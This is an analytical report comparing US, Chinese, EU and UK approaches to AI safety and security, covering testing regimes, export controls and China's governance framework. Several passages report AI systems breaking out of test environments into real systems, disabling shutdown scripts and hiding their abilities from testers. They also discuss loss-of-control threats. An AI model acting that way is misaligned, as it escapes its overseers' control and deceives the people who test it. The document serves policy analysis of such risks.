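| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
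| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Reliability and robustness, the two terms closest to "safety" in Guo and Zhang's American texts, both appear here as concerns that the countries partly share. China's industry ministry and a think tank linked to it use "reliability" much as NIST does. The evidence on robustness is weaker because it comes from two industry white papers, one of them from the technology company Alibaba.

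Working in the original languages also avoids having to translate *anquan*. SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a standard from China's market regulator, has "security" in its official English title, but CSET's translation of the title uses "safety". A computer comparison of English versions could therefore give different results depending on which translation the researcher used.

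The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because two governments can fear the same danger and classify it differently. Siddiqui and colleagues examine whether both countries worry about a given danger, while Guo and Zhang examine what each government associates with the word "safety".

Siddiqui and colleagues count dangerous chemicals as an overlap between Chinese and US policy because both sides wanted to keep chatbots from helping someone poison people. They describe a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of the law that also included gambling and pornography. In the US, Executive Order 14110 addressed how much AI would add to someone's ability to develop a chemical weapon, compared with what they could already find on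 the internet.

The two tests could still give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot might refuse every question that names a banned substance, but help a user correct a laboratory procedure if the user never names the product. It would pass a test for forbidden content and could fail a test of how much help it gives. Another chatbot that recites a well-known paragraph about a banned chemical would fail the first test, though it might tell the user almost nothing they couldn't find in a library. An American official who learned only that a model had "passed a safety evaluation" in China would not know which kind of test it had passed.

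Governments can also use different words for what may be the same concern. American AI companies list persuasion among the dangerous capabilities of their models. Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition of this danger in China, but a search for "persuasion" would miss China's long-standing regulations on algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

"Structural incommensurability" is therefore too strong a description of the American and Chinese positions, although it contains a useful warning. Officials can compare two tests of chemical knowledge by exchanging the questions and marking schemes and running both tests on the same model. This may be difficult politically, but the meaning of "safety" doesn't make it impossible. Guo and Zhang call for "mechanisms of translation" between the systems, which suggests they think translation is possible.

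Siddiqui and colleagues' results also need some caution. The researchers were looking for topics that the two countries could usefully discuss. Their grades are judgements, which two of them made independently for each case before settling disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed. Of the 30 Chinese documents, 13 came from companies, whose views may differ from the government's. The researchers collected everything in April 2024, and their American evidence relies heavily on Executive Order 14110. Both studies therefore depend partly on an order that is no longer in force. One apparent agreement also weakened during the study, when a Chinese standards committee removed a mention of chemical and biological weapons from a later draft of a standard.

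*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects earlier public statements from the same discussion. In them, experts in both countries worry about AI that escapes human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. One Chinese standard in the collection tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. It also restricts political content, and CSET, which translated it, describes some of the risks it covers as familiar around the world and others as specific to China's censored internet. A researcher could accurately quote the standard as evidence of either agreement or disagreement between the two countries.

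Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to be systematic. Their collection therefore shows that influential people in both countries held these views by 2024, but not how common the views were.

### Threats and risks

Two governments may mean the same danger but present it in ways that call for very different responses. Securitisation is the political process of presenting an issue as a serious threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of securitisation and contrasts both with ordinary politics. The last row of the table applies this distinction to the theft of model weights.

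| | Threat-based | Risk-based | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valuable, often from a named enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that officials can manage |
| What the speaker wants | Defence | Better management and resilience | A balance with other aims |
| What this can justify | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromises |
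| Example | "Our rival is stealing our best models." | "Badly protected models could end up in anyone's hands." | "Better protection would cost money that we need for research." |

The researchers analysed 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organisations and the press. Two of the official documents show how much bodies within one government can differ in emphasis. In Executive Order 14110, 20.3 per cent of the labels the researchers applied were for regulation and 1.6 per cent were for militarisation. In a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3 per cent were for regulation and 10.7 per cent were for militarisation. The report mentions China 696 times.

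This is another problem for any study that gives each country one meaning of "safety". If Guo and Zhang had used only documents from defence bodies, "adversary" might well have been near the centre of their American network. Someone comparing the United States with China should at least compare bodies that do similar jobs, such as two defence ministries or two consumer regulators.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a president's politics may also affect the framing, because threat-based texts were more common under Trump's first administration and risk-based texts under Biden. They consider the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government mostly treats AI as a risk to manage.

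They prefer risk-based policy because it doesn't need an enemy, which should make it easier for rivals to cooperate. But they accept that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. Their evidence is about language, and they don't test whether governments that talk about risks cooperate more.

A hostile motive can produce a policy that helps everyone. In one example, the United States makes its AI companies protect their model weights so that China can't copy them. This also keeps the models from criminals and terrorists, whom China has reason to fear too. If the United States instead responded to the rivalry by spending more on the race and taking less care, both countries could end up worse off. A comparison therefore has to record what a government does about a danger as well as whether it names an enemy.

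Both ways of talking are still current in Washington. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how they clashed in June and July 2026. One narrative is that development should slow down and collective action is needed to keep AI under control, and the other is that the United States should speed up and beat China. The article says that many of the big players want to believe both at once.

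## The United States: voluntary testing and control of access

The belief that the United States must speed up and beat China has shaped most of the Trump administration's AI policy. Since June 2026, however, the government has also asked companies to let it see the most capable models before almost anyone else does, though it does not require them to. It is much more willing to use compulsion when deciding who may buy American chips.

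The five questions have these short answers for civilian policy as of December 2026.

| Question | United States |
|---|---|
| What to protect | Government and critical computer systems, American AI technology, and the country's lead in AI |
| From what or whom | Hackers who use capable models, and foreign adversaries, above all China |
| Who decides | The head of an intelligence agency decides which models count; companies decide whether to take part |
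| Instrument | Voluntary testing, alongside binding export controls and contract terms |
| What others learn | Assessments of Chinese models and some technical guidance, but not the rules for testing American ones |

### From the 2023 order to the Action Plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Within days he also told officials to end Biden's other measures for regulating advanced models, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

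The AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to achieve "global dominance" by removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. According to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, the plan also proposed to deny federal AI funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws, but SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* notes that the proposal had not become law by June.

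By then the administration had begun to worry about the models themselves. Klare gives several reasons, including models that got around their guardrails and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Another was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that it could help hackers break into sensitive systems. Experts expected other companies, some of them Chinese, to match it soon. Mythos is probably the best explanation for the June order, because the order's tests measure only hacking ability.

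Some of Trump's supporters wanted AI models tested. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) called new model releases "national security events" and wanted government agencies to test the models independently. Mahmood also rejected the "safetyism" of earlier policy. Opponents of Biden's regulations could accept testing when it was presented as a defence against enemies instead of a check on American companies.

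### Executive Order 14409

Trump nearly signed a similar order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which the order Trump signed on 2 June cut to 30.

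Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the testing arrangements. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, works with the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, on classified tests of how well a model can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director determines whether a model is above a certain threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". This category is narrower than the usual meaning of "frontier model", since a model could lead the world in chemistry but fall outside it because its hacking ability is mediocre.

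Everything after that depends on the developer. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who would use their early access partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September. If testers found that the model could break into a widely used database program, they could warn the program's maker, and the banks would have October to install a fix. But the order sets no standard the model must meet and gives nobody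 the power to postpone the November launch. Klare describes the process as an independent review that allows "timely repair" of flaws. A developer may well choose to repair them, but the order does more to help the country prepare for a dangerous model than to prevent its release.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It is meant to keep teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. Other provisions direct agencies to strengthen their own defences and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools.

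Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The clause rules out such a system under section 3, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its powers under other laws, including those on exports.

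### Putting the order into effect

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but did not say how many had been received or patched. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

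Officials also finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. They briefed selected companies three days later but did not plan to publish it, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders may know more about the practice than about the document, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to follow the evaluations they were already doing.

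There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. There seems to be less reason to hide the rules for choosing trusted partners, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), wants NIST to publish them. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities, so the tests could stay classified. Using them would add some time to a process that lasts only 30 days.

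### The memorandum on national security

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, addressed to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) replaced a Biden memorandum. It defines "AI security" as protection that ensures "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems", which is the oldest of the phrase's three meanings. A chatbot that helps a customer make a poison is not an AI security problem under this definition if nobody has tampered with it, but Britain's AI Security Institute would consider it one.

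The word "safety" does not appear in the memorandum or the June order. But the memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and correct what they do, which is part of what other governments call safety.

Much of the memorandum is about dependence on suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces need. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Klare connects these rules to the dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

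The memorandum also offers AI companies help with guarding their technology. The NSA and other agencies are to share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and strengthen data centres. One threat is "malicious distillation", in which someone trains a rival model on the original model's answers. Gekker and colleagues thought companies would need this kind of help against a well-funded state. But the offer is for "willing" companies, and the least careful ones may turn it down.

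Civil liberties groups criticized the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but banning surveillance that is already unlawful adds little to existing law.

### The testing centre

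The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows Trump's September instruction that agencies call the technology "Super Intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). In November the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who had asked whether an "AI" error might have grounded the country's flights (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Researchers who search for "AI" will now miss some American policy documents.

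The centre does the unclassified testing. Its mandate includes biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so it covers dangers that the NSA's benchmarks leave out (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The centre relies on voluntary agreements with American developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

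Chinese open-weight models are easier to test because the centre doesn't need the developer's agreement. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later examined models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause publishing reports on models while they carried out the new order. The centre has since posted an assessment of a Z.ai model released that month, so any pause was short or partial.

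The centre also represents the United States abroad, where its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The June memorandum goes further and directs the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI "governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. A European official comparing test methods with the centre therefore has a reason to be careful about what to share, because the centre's staff are partly employed to resist European rules. Technical cooperation is still possible, and NIST lists recent joint work with Britain's institute.

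Decisions have moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### Controls on chips

Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules can apply to chips made in Taiwan because American companies supply the design and much of the manufacturing equipment. The United States also works with other countries on chip supply chains through Pax Silica, a group it leads.

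The Action Plan called for stronger export controls. That same summer the government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Just Security considers this a direct contradiction of the plan. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for such chips case by case.

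Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Mahmood instead wants tighter controls on chips, rented computing power and chipmaking machines. There is some evidence that restrictions hurt Chinese developers. Just Security describes how DeepSeek delayed a model after struggling to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. But such delays may be short. Mahmood estimates that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average. If that is right, chip controls have not kept advanced capabilities from other countries for long, and the government's 30-day preview would use up a third of the time defenders have.

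### The argument over mandatory review

Opponents of government review worry that it will slow American companies down. Trump gave this reason for shelving the May draft, saying he did not want a "blocker" on the country's lead over China. Other opponents distrust the reviewers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Lennett that the June order was a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and was not really voluntary. He expects officials to use such arrangements to gain influence over other matters, including what models output. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to the secret criteria and the unnamed partners.

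Senator Bernie Sanders says that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Events over the summer partly supported this criticism. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. The order does not require companies to report such incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the government needs mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate.

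Compulsory review would probably require a new law. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that existing national security statutes offer "no obvious basis" for making companies submit their models. Biden's order is only a partial counterexample, because it required companies to provide information about their models, not the models themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks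 called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control of its own regulation, often at the expense of smaller rivals.

Sacks has a point about incentives, since a large laboratory can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But the same objection applies to the present system. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy with a rulebook that only invited companies have seen, and that critics think Washington may be quietly giving some companies a head start. A statute would at least be public, and Congress could exempt small developers from it. A harder problem for Amodei's plan is that officials would have to recognise a dangerous training run before it had produced a model to test.

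### How voluntary the system is

Conner calls the June framework a "de facto" licensing system, despite its clause against licensing. The government can put pressure on companies that refuse to cooperate. After Anthropic insisted on its limits in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Klare says this essentially barred it from federal contracts, though many agencies kept using Claude while the contract dispute was in court. In June, the government also issued an order restricting Anthropic's models. Neither measure punished a refusal to join the testing framework, but developers will remember both when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

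The administration's claim to be neutral between companies is also hard to check. In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House said it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". It then chose which companies to brief, and under the order it will help choose which companies get early access to new models.

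Allied governments know little more than the companies that were left out. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner; the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. A new American model might be able to break into a French hospital's computers as easily as an American one's, but by mid-October the White House had published no procedure for the French government to get the month's warning that the US government receives.

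## China: state control, social stability and technological independence

The Chinese government publishes much more than the White House about how it wants companies to manage AI risks. Its main document on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is in its third edition and has an official English translation. But the framework is voluntary. The binding rules mostly concern services for the Chinese public, especially the content those services produce.

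For civilian policy in December 2026, the answers to the five questions are roughly these.

| Question | China |
|---|---|
| What to protect | Communist Party rule and social stability, users of AI services, critical computer systems, and access to technology |
| From what or whom | Forbidden content, "hostile forces", hackers, foreign export controls and, increasingly, AI that escapes human control |
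| Who decides | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator |
| Instrument | Binding rules for public services and labels; guidance for most other risks |
| What others learn | The framework and the weights of leading models, but little about how officials judge each model |

### Development and security

Chinese officials usually mention security (*anquan*, which also means safety) together with development. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 drew up under the CAC's guidance, gives the two equal weight in a sentence that also makes innovation the first priority and risk prevention both the starting point and the goal. Officials could cite that sentence either to promote a product or to stop it.

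In practice, China has tended to prioritize AI development. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life (Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). A state-linked think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), wants a "safety core" inside this "development flywheel". Sheehan and Singer judged in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (October 2025) that Beijing still gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both its actions and its statements.

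For China, development includes being able to do without American technology. TC260 lists export controls as a supply-chain risk, in the same part of its framework as faulty chips and software with hidden backdoors. American officials defend their chip controls as a security measure, but under this framework they are a threat to AI security.

Beijing is also wary of the American chips it can buy. When Nvidia resumed sales of the H20 in 2025, China alleged that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and it discouraged companies from using them, as Just Security recounts. The worry may well have been sincere, but the advice also served the government's goal of getting companies to buy Chinese chips.

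### Rules for public services

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have interpreted this broadly, so a public chatbot normally has to register before its launch. An app that only calls a model somebody else has registered goes through a lighter local procedure. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), so the rules create a lot of paperwork for companies and regulators.

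A 2024 TC260 standard, the forerunner of the market regulator's 2025 standard, shows what the assessment involves. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

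A model can pass the main test while giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable as a safety standard, but it offers little security, because someone who wants instructions for an attack needs only one of those 100 answers.

After launch, the company is responsible for what its service generates. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating and remove that content, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities.

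Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, normally with both a visible label and a second one in the file's metadata. If someone posts a generated photograph of a flood that never happened, the social media platform has to check the metadata and tell viewers that the picture is artificial. If the user has removed the metadata but the platform still detects signs of AI, it must mark the picture as suspected AI content. The rules make casual deception harder, but a determined forger can use software that adds no labels.

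The interim measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it. This exemption makes sense if the main danger is what a chatbot might tell citizens, but much less sense if a model could escape the laboratory.

Chinese officials have started to write rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes joint guidelines from May 2026 under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions.

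### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has released a version of the framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first version to a declaration of goals and principles. Version 2.0, released in 2025, added a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps three broad categories of risk and adds a separate framework for agents.

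| Category | What it covers | Examples in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | Invented facts, poisoned training data, stolen weights, loss of chip supplies |
| Application | Harm that arises when people put AI to use | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Wider effects on society and humanity | Damage to social structures, the environment or ethical norms; AI beyond human control |

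The first category includes AI security in its oldest sense, and the other two are mostly about protecting people and states from AI.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Its drafters worried that a defect in one model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. They proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, a response Sheehan and Singer reasonably found unsatisfying.

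Version 3.0 covers the weaknesses of both open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards depend on one company, whose rules outsiders can hardly inspect. Both points are fair, but the balance also suits China, because a strict rule against releasing weights would hurt its own industry most. Zhou Li notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that the country's three leading models, from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), all have open weights and cost a fraction of what comparable American models do.

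The same essay praises Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for beating Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including people who want to attack Chinese computers. Such models can also help defenders. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, used an earlier Zhipu model to investigate a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents because more restricted American models had been less useful.

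The drafters first speculated about loss of control and now cite reported incidents. In 2024 they wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that its intelligence might increase suddenly, and they recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The 2026 text cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It lists this behavior, along with inventing facts, among the inherent risks of models. The preface also says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace.

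None of this obliges a company to do anything. On state television's *News 1+1* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said the framework isn't compulsory law but described it as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to NIST's voluntary framework in the United States, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and some of those on labelling were in force by the following autumn.

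Standards for more dangerous behaviour may take longer, because someone must first develop tests for it. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on state radio's website, a CAC official said that China urgently needed routine professional testing for poisoned data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

### Stronger warnings in 2026

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) translates him as also calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system as well, and two months later TC260 put almost the same list into its framework. The repetition shows that his words had become guidance for the bureaucracy, though the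 drafters may not have reached his conclusion independently.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had a different emphasis. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that, in an article published on 13 September, he warned that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security. InternetUA's *Head of Chinese Intelligence Warns of AI Risks* (2026) reports that his greatest concern was "hostile forces" using fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours and deepen social divisions. He also expected AI to help foreign spies gather state and commercial secrets.

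Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. Mythos had also alarmed the Trump administration, but China has no early-access arrangement with Anthropic, so Chinese defenders may first encounter a model when somebody uses it against them. Chen called for a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents as a response to technology that is outpacing the law.

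The article appeared just as Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower AI development. Beijing rejected the American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

Legislation has also become a higher priority. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

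The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

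According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning includes no call to slow down, and it takes up only a sentence or two of a long essay that also discusses deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries.

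### China's case to other countries

Much of the *Qiushi* essay repeats a position China has been developing since its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. China followed the initiative with a 2024 plan to help poorer countries build AI capacity and a global action plan in July 2025.

China released its action plan three days after Trump's, and Just Security contrasts the two. In thirteen recommendations, China promises to respect sovereignty, support developing countries and work towards common standards for computing power and safety. The plan doesn't mention the United States, but its message to developing countries is that they can have AI without accepting American leadership. China has since launched a new body, WAICO, to spread that message.

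The *Qiushi* essay supports the appeal with World Bank figures, according to which a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of venture capital in the field. According to the essay, most developing countries have had little share in AI's progress and little say in the rules.

Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security is part of the same argument. In July he criticised countries that expand the concept to justify restrictions on AI, and Chen later accused countries with an advantage in AI of using it to control technology and monopolise standards. The obvious target is American export controls. The complaint is reasonable to the extent that the controls protect American companies' market position, but Chen's own idea of national security is also very broad, extending to ideology and online rumours. Beijing seems to object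 mainly to security measures that cut China off from technology.

### Two readings of Beijing's warnings

One reading is that Beijing is coming to share the worries of researchers who think frontier AI could escape human control. The three versions of the framework support this reading, since each treats the danger more concretely than the last. Sheehan and Singer also think that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the UN a week later. Officials who only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to aim it at a domestic audience.

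The party also has a selfish reason to worry, because any AI that escapes human control is also outside the party's control. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which gave Chinese laboratories a warning of their own.

The other reading is that safety language mostly serves diplomacy and control at home. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China has so far treated model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They think its diplomacy wins goodwill and markets for Chinese companies even if it is more performance than substance. Their article appeared in May, before Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay, but the binding rules they describe have changed little since and still concentrate on content.

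Other evidence also suggests that concern about loss of control has limits. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the risk as real but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the framework's preface warns about.

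The two readings are compatible, because a government can fear an AI that nobody controls and still use that fear to win friends abroad and tighten censorship at home. The evidence of concern is now fairly strong, especially in documents for Chinese readers, but there is much weaker evidence that Beijing has given anything up because of concern about loss of control. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, has collected many encouraging Chinese statements, but more of them would not help much in deciding between the readings.

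We would learn more from actions that required some sacrifice. For example, regulators could delay a politically harmless model because it deceived its testers, or tell foreign governments about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model even if the news embarrassed the company. The *Qiushi* essay instead suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. This approach is sensible diplomacy between rivals, but it is a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival.

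The promised AI law should be a better test. If it mainly extends the content rules to agents, the sceptics will have a good case. If it requires companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek to test unreleased models for attempts to escape, and to keep the weights private when a model fails, the law will be hard to explain as censorship or diplomacy. Such a law would restrict the open-weight releases that have made Chinese AI popular abroad.

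## The European Union and the United Kingdom: binding law and government testing

The European Union (EU) already has the kind of broad AI law that China has promised. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) binds companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It excludes military uses, and legislators have postponed many of its main duties. Britain relies more on a government laboratory, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

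| Question | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The public and the country's computer systems |
| From what or whom | Risky uses of AI, and very capable models | Attackers and criminals who use AI, and models that escape control |
| Who decides | The European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for other AI | Companies, which control both the release of their models and access to them |
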